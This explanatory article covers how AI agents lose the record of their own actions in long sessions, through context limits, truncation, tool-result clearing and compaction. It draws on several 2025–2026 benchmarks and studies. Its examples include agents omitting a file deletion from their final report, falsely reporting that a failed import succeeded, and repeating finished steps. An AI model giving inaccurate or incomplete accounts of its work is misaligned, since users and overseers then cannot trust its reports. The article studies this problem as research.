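# How AI agents lose the record of their own actions in long sessions

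## What an agent's action history is and where it is kept

An AI agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and carrying out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or running a command. When the agent finishes, it usually tells its user what it did. The model writes this report from the text it has been given at that point. That text covers everything that happened in a short session, but a long session often exceeds the model's text limit, so the software around the model removes older steps or replaces them with a summary. The agent may then unintentionally leave out things it did or describe them wrongly.

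### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the *harness* (some papers say "scaffold"). At the start of a job, it combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either an ordinary message or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool call, appends the result to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, which the harness shows to the user before waiting for a reply.

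In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) use OpenAI's coding agent Codex as their reference for this loop and find the same core design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents. A single user request can keep the loop running for a long time. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer, mentions hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

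An *action* is one tool call. Tirmazi and colleagues describe a session with three actions. The user asks Codex to fix a TypeError in `main.py`. The model requests `cat main.py`, and the harness returns the file's contents. The model then requests a patch, and the harness applies it and returns a confirmation. Finally, the model requests `pytest`, which runs the tests and prints a long output.

Write a_1 for the first action and o_1 for its result (o for "observation"), a_2 and o_2 for the next pair, and so on. After t actions the *action history* is

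H_t = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, ..., a_t, o_t)

so the main.py session has the history H_3 = (read the file, its contents, patch the file, the confirmation, run the tests, their output). Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, use almost the same notation, except that their sequence opens with an observation, because their agent sees its surroundings before it does anything. They point out that agents typically choose each action with the full history as input. This is a safe default, since nothing has gone missing, but H_t only ever gets longer.

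### Tokens and the context window

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is about four characters per token, or 75 words per 100 tokens. The exact count depends on the model. Willison, in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's notice that the same input produces roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens in Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6.

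The text that goes into one call is the *context*, and the *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of 1 million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words of English. Agents still fill the window quickly because they mostly read files and program output.

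Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a short session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with illustrative token costs. Instructions, project notes and the like take up about 7,850 tokens before the user has typed a word. The user then asks for a fix to a login bug. The agent reads four files, at 1,100 to 2,400 tokens each and 6,900 together. A search through the code costs 600 tokens, two edits cost 1,000 and a test run costs 1,200. Adding the model's own prose and some small automatic insertions, the fix comes to eight actions and about 11,800 tokens. In a window of 200,000 tokens there is room for

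(200,000 − 7,850) / 11,800 ≈ 16 such fixes, or about 130 actions.

A window of 1 million tokens would hold about 670 actions at the same rate. These figures are rough, since a single large result can greatly reduce the number of actions that fit. In Tirmazi and colleagues' main.py example, the output of one test run pushes the session over its limit at the third action.

The results take up far more space than the requests. The command `cat main.py` is only a few tokens long, while the file it prints may run to thousands. A harness can therefore save most of the space by dropping old results and keeping the list of what the agent did, though not every harness does this.

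Cost is a reason to cut the history even before the window is full. Every call sends the whole history again, so the total text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, as Bolin acknowledges for Codex. At the rate above, with one action per call, the model would process about 13 million input tokens over 130 actions, even though the final history would be less than 200,000 tokens long. Providers reduce the cost by reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the text, but the reused tokens still take up space in the window.

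Nothing is removed from a full context window automatically, at least when a developer calls the model directly. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface rejects the request with an error. Some software therefore has to select what to leave out before anyone knows which steps the agent will need later.

### What the model keeps between calls

The model keeps nothing from a session between one call and the next. OpenAI's developer guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's interface works the same way by default, and *Using the Messages API* instructs developers to send the full conversation history with each request. The model's weights hold what it learned in training, but they don't hold the file it opened two minutes ago. When an agent takes its ninetieth action, the model reads the earlier eighty-nine, or whatever remains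 of them, as text from the beginning.

Both companies will also store a conversation on their own servers, so the developer doesn't have to send all of it each time. This doesn't give the model a memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in the chain as input on each new call.

A model's only record of its earlier actions is the text it receives with each call. According to Anthropic's instructions, earlier messages attributed to the model "don't have to come from Claude", and developers can write them themselves. If a developer inserts a message in which the model claims to have run the tests, the model can check that claim only against the surrounding text, though it might notice that the message fits badly there. Similarly, if the harness deletes the passage in which the agent removed a file, the next call starts from a history without that removal.

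An agent "remembers" an action only if a trace of the action is in the agent's current context or it can look one up.

An agent can look up its past actions only if they were stored somewhere it can reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps each session as an append-only log, meaning that new events go on the end and old ones stay unchanged. The log sits outside the context window, and a function named `getEvents()` fetches any stretch of it, such as the events just before a particular action. Someone still has to think to fetch them, though, and an agent with no trace of an action in its context may have no reason to look for it.

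### Four records of one session

A session leaves traces in several places, and they seldom match.

The *action log* is the record of tool calls that the harness writes as they happen. The agent doesn't write it, so a model's mistaken beliefs about its own past can't enter it. If the harness also stores the results, the log contains all of H_t. The log lists calls but not their effects, so a shell command that deletes a thousand files appears as a single entry.

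The *working context* is the text the model will read at its next call. Early in a session it contains the whole history, but Tirmazi and colleagues observe that agents often later send the model only a shortened version while keeping the full transcript in storage. The context can also lack some actions from the start. In Anthropic's simulated session, the main agent hands some research to a *subagent*, a helper with its own separate context window. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result, so the file reads never enter the main agent's context.

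An agent's actions also leave changes in the world, such as edited files, database entries and sent messages. These changes persist even if no record mentions them, but they are poor evidence of what caused them. A missing file doesn't show who removed it. In Anthropic's simulation, a formatting program also runs automatically after each edit, so some changes to the files don't come from the agent's actions. Reading and searching usually change nothing, so inspecting the files afterwards won't reveal them.

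The *self-report* is the agent's account of what it did, usually its last message. It is often the only one of the four that the user reads carefully. A Claude Code user sees a line such as "Read auth.ts" go by in the terminal, but not the 2,400 tokens that the model received.

A self-report can claim too much as well as too little. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that ends with the message "Your flight has been booked". The booking exists only if it is in the airline's database, and the message doesn't prove that it is. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript of a test from its *outcome*, the state of the agent's environment when the test ends.

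To follow one action through all four, suppose an agent fixing the login bug deletes a file of saved sessions early on because the tests keep failing on it. The agent then takes two hundred more actions and writes its final message.

- The action log has the deletion, with the exact command.
- The file is gone from the disk.
- The working context had the deletion for a while, until the harness cut the early part of the history to make room.
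- The self-report describes the bug fix and the new tests. The deletion isn't in it, because the model wrote the report from a context that no longer contained any deletion.

The user loses a file and finds out later, perhaps much later. Someone with the log could have found the deletion in a minute.

An action that appears in the log but not in the self-report is an *omission*. Many omissions are harmless. In Anthropic's simulated session, the agent summarizes the login fix as "Fixed token rotation. Added regression test. All tests pass." This covers the two edits and the test run but leaves out four file reads and a search, which nobody would want in the summary. Leaving out the deleted file does matter, but a count of missing actions wouldn't distinguish it from the harmless omissions.

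The deletion could be missing from the report for different reasons. The command might still have been in the context, word for word, when the model wrote its report, and the model failed to use it. The harness might have removed the command by dropping the early steps or blanking out old results, as the example assumed. Or the harness might have replaced the early steps with a summary (a process known as *compaction*) that mentioned only some "cleanup of test data". The user receives the same incomplete report in each case, but the repair is different. The agent needs a way to recover a step that was removed, or something to check a misleading summary against. Neither would help if the command was still in the context.

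## Forgetting actions that are still in the context window

An agent can leave out or misjudge something it did even when the full record is still in its context. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states that agents can fail to use evidence as well as lose it.

Suppose the command that deleted the file of saved sessions is still in the context when the agent writes its report. The model may overlook it because it is one short command among many similar ones. It may find the command but miss a later change, such as a restore from backup, and wrongly report that the file is gone. Or it may base its report mostly on the latest test runs and its plan, which never included a deletion. A larger window wouldn't help in any of these cases.

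### Older tests with supplied documents

Early research on this problem used documents rather than actions. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models often used a fact near the beginning or end of a long prompt but missed it when it was in the middle. The database company Chroma reported in *Context Rot* (2025) that models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) cites findings of this kind as a reason to show agents selected parts of their history instead of all of it. Such findings are also a reason for a harness to compact the history before the window is full.

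These tests give the model text that somebody else wrote. So does LongMemEval, which *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes as asking questions about up to roughly 500 past chat sessions, or 1.5 million tokens. In an agent's own history, the agent's reasoning may sit right next to an action, which could make the action easier to find, but the same test command may also appear forty times. A score on supplied documents therefore doesn't measure how well an agent recalls what it did.

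### Questions about another agent's session

Two benchmarks from early 2026 come closer because they supply a record of an agent at work. The model being tested still only reads this log and answers questions about it, rather than taking the actions itself.

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on sessions from six kinds of work, including web browsing, software engineering and games. Each session has twelve questions, for a total of 2,496. The sessions average 57,000 tokens, well within the window of about 400,000 that the paper reports for GPT 5.2, but the model answered only 72% of the questions correctly. It did better at recalling what happened and in what order (77%) than at working out the state of things after a series of changes (66%). Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 61% and 49% on the same two kinds of question. A grader based on Qwen3-32B marked all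 the answers, so small differences deserve little weight.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the model without making it search for evidence. They used a simulated grid world in which a program can identify exactly which steps contain the evidence for each question, and they showed the model only those steps. Accuracy was still only 46%, and better retrieval couldn't have prevented the errors because the model already had the right steps.

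In simulated sessions of increasing length, Qwen3 models that read the whole record performed well up to about 32,000 tokens, then got sharply worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed context window, so some of it may reflect how much text these particular models can handle rather than overlooked entries.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on generated logs of a guessing game, ranging from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The player searches for a hidden item by querying tools and making guesses, and after each wrong guess learns which attributes matched. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got much worse beyond 256,000 tokens. At 1 million, GPT-4.1 scored below 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40%, while Grok 4.1 stayed above 50% at 2 million. All three are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

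Even at a fixed length of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy varied with the type of question and the length of the turns. On questions about the game's feedback, it scored 47% when the log consisted of hundreds of short turns and 68% when it consisted of a few long ones. On questions about tool output, it scored 36% with the short turns and 25% with the long ones. Fang and colleagues attribute these differences to how much text a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one answer. The average was 536 tokens in the easiest of the four conditions and 11,440 in the hardest, and accuracy fell steadily as the amount rose. Four averages from one model are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. If it holds for an agent's own history, "Did you delete the sessions file?" should be much easier to answer than "Which files did you delete?"

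Some apparent recall was also background knowledge. The hidden items were Pokémon, which the models know from training. GPT-4.1 could deduce the item from the log about 30–40% of the time in shorter sessions. When Fang and colleagues replaced all the names and attributes with codes, nearly every model scored close to zero.

The main results of both benchmarks are grouped by session length and question type, not by a step's position in the session. They therefore don't show whether agents overlook steps in the middle of a log the way models overlook information in the middle of a document.

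### Repeating a finished step

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how well agents keep track of their own actions. The agent manages a purchasing project, and over 44 turns the user asks for the project's steps out of order. To carry out a step, the agent writes a booking line with the step's code and the work order number from the user's request. Its instructions are to perform each step only once.

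At certain turns the user sets a trap by mentioning a finished step again, with a new work order number but no instruction to redo the work. The agent should confirm that the step is done. If it writes a new booking line, it has done the step twice.

The whole conversation stays in the context window. Zhang and colleagues took 248 of these trap turns from ten-step projects run by Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies for each version. They also repeated the test on 100 trap turns in which the agent acted through real tool calls instead of written lines. The table gives the share of replies that repeated the finished step.

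| What changed | Written booking lines | Real tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 9% |
| The agent's earlier booking, reworded as prose | 36% | 8% |
| The agent's earlier booking, erased | 79% | 13% |
| An accurate checklist in the user's message | 10% | 2% |
| A note in the user's message that the step is done and not to redo it | 1% | 0% |

With written lines, erasing the earlier booking nearly quadrupled the repeats, so the model was clearly relying on its record. It still repeated one step in five when the record was in its context. With real tools, repeats were rarer and erasing the record made much less difference. Deployed agents work through tools, so the second column is probably the better guide to their behavior.

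The replies suggest that the model checked the history for a step's prerequisites but not for the step itself. In one run of the written version, with random sampling switched off, it repeated 52 steps, and in 42 of those replies it never mentioned that the step was already done. Typically it named the step, confirmed that its prerequisites were complete, and booked it.

Other repeats weren't caused by forgetting. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated 103 steps in the same kind of run, and in 58 cases it stated that the step was already done, then wrote the booking line anyway. With real tools it repeated only 2% of steps. So a repeated action doesn't by itself show that the agent has forgotten the first one, even when the repeat comes after compaction.

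Letting the model reason before each reply made error-free sessions much more common. In the ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B's share of sessions without an error rose from 38% to 80%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, made no errors in any of its 32 sessions when it reasoned, compared with 11 error-free sessions out of 32 when it didn't.

This experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent recalls its own actions, but it measures whether the agent uses the record of those actions when deciding what to do. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the agent to list its completed steps at the end, and an agent that repeats a step might still list it correctly.

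### Keeping track of a state that changes

An agent can also find every relevant entry and still be wrong about the current state. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied this with a small file system of three log files and a report. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked one. Its first observation lists which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and names the file, but doesn't report whether it is now locked.

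The full history of commands and observations stays in the context, and it always determines the answer. Let L be the last lock value that the history establishes for a file (1 for locked, 0 for unlocked), and let k be the number of flips announced since. Then

current lock = (L + k) mod 2

A file that started unlocked and has flipped three times is locked. A short program can replay the history and get this right every time.

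Mouseli and Moayedi measured how often attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the rate was 22.8% when it answered directly and between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.5-9B's rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Nearly all of the benefit came from reasoning just before acting. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns in the context lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

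Old reasoning did help in sessions twice as long, where it cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that agents scored as well with only their latest reasoning (0.872) as with all of it, but dropped to 0.675 with none. Older reasoning seems to matter mainly when it contains a conclusion that the agent hasn't recorded elsewhere, such as in a file.

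Old notes can go out of date. In 75 test cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a flip locked it. When the model answered directly, it moved the locked file in 31 cases if its note was still in the context, but in only 10 if the note was gone. When it reasoned first with the note in context, it moved the file in 21 cases. In each of those 21, the history already contained an earlier flip of the same file, so the model may have mistaken the new announcement for the old one. In a rerun, labeling each announcement with its position in the session cut the errors from 26 to 13. This looks like another case of the model confusing similar entries, here in a session of only eight turns.

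Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the model directly whether a given file was locked, which is the part of the experiment most like a self-report. They scored how reliably the model rated locked files as more likely to be locked than unlocked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 for files that hadn't flipped since their last known value. For files that had flipped an odd number of times, it scored 0.28, well below guessing, which means it tended to give the outdated value. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. An agent that describes the state of its work without reasoning first could make the same mistake and tell the user something false, rather than just leave something out.

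Poor tracking does not explain the whole 22.8%, though. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file that the history explicitly listed as locked and whose status hadn't changed since, so the model didn't have to infer it. In a separate test on saved histories, placing an accurate table of locks right before the command lowered the violation rate only from 49% to 32%, whereas the model's own reasoning lowered it to 6%. Much of the benefit of reasoning came from applying the rule about locked files to information already in the context.

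Both models are small and come from one developer, and the sessions are very short. Larger models would probably do better at this task, but real agents' histories also contain far more changes.

### The pull of recent text and the agent's own plan

Mouseli and Moayedi then tested what the model does when its reasoning conflicts with its history. They made 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between the two. With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file. With reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). In those 43 pairs, the history still showed that the file was locked, but the model followed its reasoning, which was both the more recent text and its plan. If an agent's reasoning contains a mistake about what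 it did earlier, a correct record further up in the context may not override it.

Attention weights show more directly which parts of the history a model draws on. For every token it writes, the model assigns weights to the earlier tokens that determine how much each contributes to the computation. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, measured these weights in coding agents. At the end of one session, blocks of text that made up 10% of the history received 65% of the attention on it.

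The attention went largely to text relevant to the current task. Yang and colleagues examined 64 points in eight sessions where one user request followed another. They selected the blocks that had received the most attention during the first request, up to 10% of the text. These blocks contained about 68% of the identifiers, such as file and function names, that came up during the next request, with rarer identifiers given more weight. A selection made with knowledge of the next request reached 71%.

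Yang and colleagues held 32 histories fixed and varied only the request. Asking about a different file shifted 10.1% of the attention on average, while rewording the same request shifted 5.3%.

This pattern suits an agent making its next edit, but it may suit a final report less well, because the report should include steps that later work never returned to. An early deletion that nothing else depended on would probably get little attention, and a request to "summarize what you did" doesn't name the deleted file. However, Yang and colleagues didn't test reports, and low attention doesn't prove that a model can't recall an entry.

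A full history can make an agent worse at its task. In one test, the user revealed the requirements for a program bit by bit. Two models scored 19.8 and 41.2 percentage points higher when the history kept every user message but dropped much of the rest. Perhaps the models' own outdated attempts had misled them, although the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. On larger coding tasks, roughly halving the history made little difference to quality.

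Agents still need some of their older history. *CarryOn* (2026), a system that selects which parts of the history to show an agent at each step, took 31% to 49% of its selections from ten or more steps back, depending on the benchmark.

### Vending-Bench and breakdowns in long runs

*Vending-Bench* (2025), a test by the research company Andon Labs, provides the best-known evidence that long runs can fail for reasons other than lost memory. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees over more than 20 million tokens per run. Each task is simple, and the better models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs. But every model also had runs that broke down, in which agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in what Andon Labs called "meltdown" loops. According to The Decoder's summary, a breakdown typically started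 when the agent misjudged its situation, for example by believing that an order had arrived when it hadn't.

Andon Labs found no clear correlation between these failures and the point at which the context window filled up, and took this as a sign that memory limits weren't the cause. The result is evidence against truncation as the main cause, because failures caused by early steps dropping out of the window should have clustered after it filled. It provides much less evidence about forgetting inside the window, which can happen at any point in a run. An agent that believed its order had arrived may have had the correct delivery date in its context the whole time.

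Later versions haven't settled the matter. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor that covers a full simulated year and adds complications such as dishonest suppliers. Its headline score averages five runs, which shows how well a model did but not why a run failed. In a 2026 talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and that the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse. He attributed the drop to Anthropic removing some training in business skills. If he is right, a model can get worse at long runs without any change in its memory.

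By contrast, ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments* (2026), a software vendor's summary of Andon Labs' work, lists "context window degradation" among the problems Andon Labs ran into. This second-hand account carries less weight than the 2025 measurement. To find the cause of a particular breakdown, someone would have to check what was in the agent's context when it went wrong. If the delivery date was there, the agent overlooked or misread it; otherwise, the harness had removed it.

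## Truncation and the clearing of old tool results

The simplest way for a harness to make room is to delete old text without describing what it deleted. This needs no extra model call and adds no false statements to the context. But the agent can then report only what the remaining text supports, and which text remains depends on the deletion method.

Suppose an agent is preparing a company's sales figures. At step 7 it loads a file of 5,000 orders into a database with the command `import_orders march.csv --skip-errors`. It had noticed some malformed dates and added the flag so that one bad row wouldn't stop the import. The command prints 300 lines, with "188 rows rejected: invalid date" somewhere in the middle and "Import finished" at the end. At step 60 the user asks whether the March import worked.

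### What each method removes

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, write each turn of a session as

T_i = (r_i, a_i, o_i)

which adds the agent's reasoning before the action, r_i, to the action and result. The methods differ in which of these they delete.

*Truncation* removes whole turns. The harness either drops the oldest messages until the rest fits or keeps only the last n turns. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, has a "trim" setting that drops the oldest messages and keeps a chosen percentage of the input. If a harness instead keeps the last 20 turns, step 7 disappears at step 28. A harness can exempt the user's original request from truncation, as the programming site indepth.dev notes. The context may then still contain the instruction to import the orders but no record that the agent has done so.

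A harness can also shorten a single long output. Docker's agent software keeps the beginning and end of an oversized result, on the grounds that these are usually the most informative parts, and replaces the middle with a marker. In the example, this kind of cut removes the rejected rows, which were in the middle, and keeps a last line that suggests all went well.

*Tool-result clearing*, which Lindenbauer and colleagues call observation masking, deletes old results but keeps the calls. At turn t, the model reads

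o'_i = p_i if i < t − M, and o'_i = o_i otherwise

where M is the number of recent results to keep and p_i is a placeholder such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." With M = 10, the result of step 7 disappears at step 18. Some harnesses clear the arguments of old calls too. Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning*, about the company's coding agent Rovo Dev, argues that tool inputs often matter less later than the outcome they produced. That is reasonable as long as the outcome is still on record somewhere.

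Finally, a harness can delete earlier reasoning but keep the calls and results. The remaining record would show that the import rejected 188 rows, but not why the agent used `--skip-errors`. If the user asked why, the agent would have to guess from the command.

The table shows what the agent can still report at step 60 about step 7, assuming the method has already been applied to step 7 and no later text mentions the import.

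| Method | That it ran | Arguments | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest messages, or keep the last 20 turns | No | No | No | No |
| Cut the output to its beginning and end | Yes | Yes | Only "Import finished" | Yes |
| Clear old results | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clear old results and arguments | At most the tool's name | No | No | Yes |
| Delete earlier reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

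### Reporting on a command whose result is gone

After truncation, the agent has no trace of the import, so it would probably omit the import from a final report. If the user asks about it, the agent can check the database or say it doesn't know.

After clearing, the model reads the import command, a placeholder and 52 later steps, none of which mentions a problem. The accurate answer is "I ran it, but I no longer have the output." But the model could easily answer "Yes, I imported the March orders", because most commands succeed and nothing in the context points to a failure. That would be false, though not intended to deceive. Keeping the command without its output can therefore make a false report more likely than dropping the whole turn would. This is a prediction from what the context contains, not a measured effect.

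If the agent commented on the failure at the time, it may still have a record of it after the tool result is cleared. For example, if its reasoning at step 8 was "188 rows rejected, fix the dates later", that sentence remains when only results are cleared. Inspect's "edit" setting can remove old reasoning as well as old results, and the comment is then lost unless the agent also put it in an ordinary message or a file.

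People usually defend clearing old tool results by saying that the agent can get them back. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, says that clearing is for "re-fetchable" results and that an agent that needs the data "just calls the tool again". Its example is a research agent that reads eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each. The argument works in that case because reading a document again returns the same text.

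Rerunning the command doesn't work for the import. It could load the same orders twice, or the database might reject them as duplicates, and in either case the new output would describe the second run. The agent would do better to count the rows in the table and compare the count with the file, but it has to suspect a problem first.

### Default settings in current products

Developers have to turn on Anthropic's tool-result clearing. By default, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*, it starts when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens and clears the oldest results first, keeping those of the three most recent tool uses. The arguments of the calls stay visible unless the developer chooses to clear them too. An agent using tokens at the rate of the simulated login-fix session described earlier would reach the threshold after about 62 actions. It would then have a record of all 62 calls but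 the results of only three.

A developer can exempt particular tools from clearing, which would protect the import's result if the agent used a separate database tool. But many coding agents run nearly everything through one shell tool, and exempting it would keep all the bulky output too. Anthropic also offers a memory tool that lets the model write notes to files. When both clearing and the memory tool are on, the model gets an automatic warning as the context approaches the threshold, so it can write down the rejected rows. The developer's software keeps the full history, so someone can still find the result there.

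Anthropic has a separate setting for *thinking blocks*, the passages in which its models reason before they answer or act. By default, it keeps the thinking from all earlier turns for recent models, but only from the last turn for models before Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5. One turn in Anthropic's sense can still include several tool calls.

Reasoning can also disappear as a side effect of other edits. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company's servers check that nothing before a thinking block has changed when a request uses Claude Fable 5.1. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, they reject a request that fails the check, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected blocks. If a harness does its own clearing and blanks the output of step 7, the agent could lose its reasoning from every later turn, including any note about the rejected rows.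 Anthropic's clearing doesn't cause this problem because it runs on the company's servers.

The open-source coding agent OpenCode has changed its approach to clearing old tool results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026, found that OpenCode's optional pruning protected the newest 40,000 tokens of tool output and ran only if it could remove more than 20,000 from the rest. An agent with 55,000 tokens of tool output would lose nothing, while one with 65,000 would lose about 25,000. Another reading of the code, *OpenCode Context Management Research*, adds that pruning skips the last two user turns and certain protected tools. But OpenCode's documentation for version 2 states that the setting "currently has no runtime effect", so turning it on in that version clears nothing.

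OpenAI's Codex limits the length of each tool output when it arrives. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives an example limit of 12,000 tokens, about 9,000 English words. If the user sets no limit, Codex uses the model's default. According to *Codex CLI Output Control* (2026), a third-party guide, Codex shortens an oversized output before storing it in the conversation history. If the line about the 188 rows is in the part Codex removes, the model never sees it, and the stored conversation can't restore it. Anthropic's method is safer in this respect because the model reads the whole result at least once and the original remains in storage.

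### Masking compared with summaries in The Complexity Trap

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether agents work as well when the harness masks old tool results as when a model summarizes the old turns. They ran the coding agent SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with up to 250 turns per issue. Tool results made up about 84% of an average turn in their preliminary runs, so masking could remove a lot of text without changing the record of the agent's reasoning or actions.

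The masking condition kept the last ten results. In the summary condition, a model condensed 21 turns at a time and the harness left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

| Model | Nothing removed | Old results masked | Old turns summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
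| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost for four of the five setups, and it usually solved about as many issues as summaries or the full history. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, for which both masking and summaries significantly lowered the solve rate, summaries more so. That setup solved more issues than the same model without reasoning, so shortening the history may do more harm to agents that make better use of it, but one model is not enough to tell.

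The right window size also depends on the harness. Lindenbauer and colleagues tried masking in a second agent, OpenHands, on 50 issues. Performance dropped sharply with a window of ten results and recovered after they tuned the window size. The larger window they tested was 58 results. They suspect that OpenHands needs a larger window because it keeps failed attempts in the history, whereas SWE-agent removes retries caused by syntax errors. SWE-agent's history therefore lacks some failed actions even before masking.

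These results don't show whether an agent can accurately report what it did. SWE-bench tests the code the agent leaves behind and counts an issue as solved if the tests pass. Two agents that end with the same code get the same score, even if one deleted a file along the way and restored it, or finished with a false account of what it had done. Measuring this would require comparing the agent's report with the action log.

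An agent may perform well on its task and still report inaccurately on what it did. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that the most recent context is often sufficient for software agents. Recent context may well be enough for writing the next edit, but a report has to cover the whole session. They chose the ten-result window because it gave the best task performance, and a window chosen for accurate reports might be much larger.

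They also tried a combination in which the harness masks old results first and summarizes only after 43 more turns. It cost 7% less than masking alone on a subset of 50 issues. The summarizing model receives the original results rather than the placeholders, so the summary might include a failure that the agent could no longer see.

### Structured eviction

Age is a crude guide to what an agent still needs. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) describe a scheme called Context Window Lifecycle, in which the agent labels its work as it goes and a fixed program uses the labels to decide what to delete.

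The agent uses a tool to mark the beginning and end of each *episode*, a group of related steps. It labels each episode as exploration, such as reading files, or as action, such as editing them. When it opens an action episode, it also lists the earlier explorations that the action depends on. The program infers from the labels what is safe to delete, so the agent doesn't have to mark it.

Deletion starts when the context exceeds a budget, 80,000 tokens in the main tests. The program picks the oldest finished action episode, or the oldest exploration if no action episodes are left. It can't delete any part of an exploration while an action that depends on it remains in the context. The program deletes from the chosen episode in stages. If the episode is an exploration, it removes the agent's reasoning first. It then removes bulky search results, then file reads and shell commands with their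 outputs, and finally the whole episode. It checks the budget after each stage and stops once the context fits. It never deletes the user's messages.

Records of actions are removed first because the actions' effects are already in the environment. If the agent has edited a file, for example, it can still read the edit on disk.

This order is nearly the reverse of what is needed to report what the agent did. When the agent closes an exploration, it has to write a short description of what it learned, which remains after the program deletes the rest of the episode. The tool rejects a description for an action episode, so once the program has removed the episode, the agent's context may still contain a note on what it read before the import, but nothing on the import itself.

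The environment is a poor substitute for the missing record. After step 7, the database contains 4,812 new orders and no sign of which command added them. The other 188 orders aren't in the table, and an agent won't notice that unless it compares the table with the original file. Semenov and Dorofeev's harness also adds the output of `git status`, a list of changed files in the project, to every prompt. This would help an agent report its uncommitted file edits, but it wouldn't show a database import or a sent email.

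An agent without a record of the import might also run it again. In the purchasing experiment described earlier, erasing the record of a finished step made agents repeat it more often, though only slightly when they used real tools. Semenov and Dorofeev report that in longer sessions their agent sometimes went back over old material or kept repeating actions without apparent progress. They couldn't tell whether their scheme caused this or the model would have done it anyway.

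Under this scheme, GPT-5.4 worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, in one continuous session of over 80 million tokens. It scored 68.25% on average, compared with 68.40% when each task had a fresh session. On three other benchmarks, the two conditions differed by at most three percentage points. The comparison shows that a long history managed this way doesn't interfere with new work. But the Terminal-Bench tasks are independent, so the agent could complete each one without knowing anything about the others. It was not asked at the end what it had done in the earlier tasks, so the scores don't measure whether it could still recall them.

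With smaller budgets, the agent did forget some things. At around 50,000 tokens, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent re-examined parts of the code. It could recover that information by rereading the files, but this wouldn't work for the output of a one-time command.

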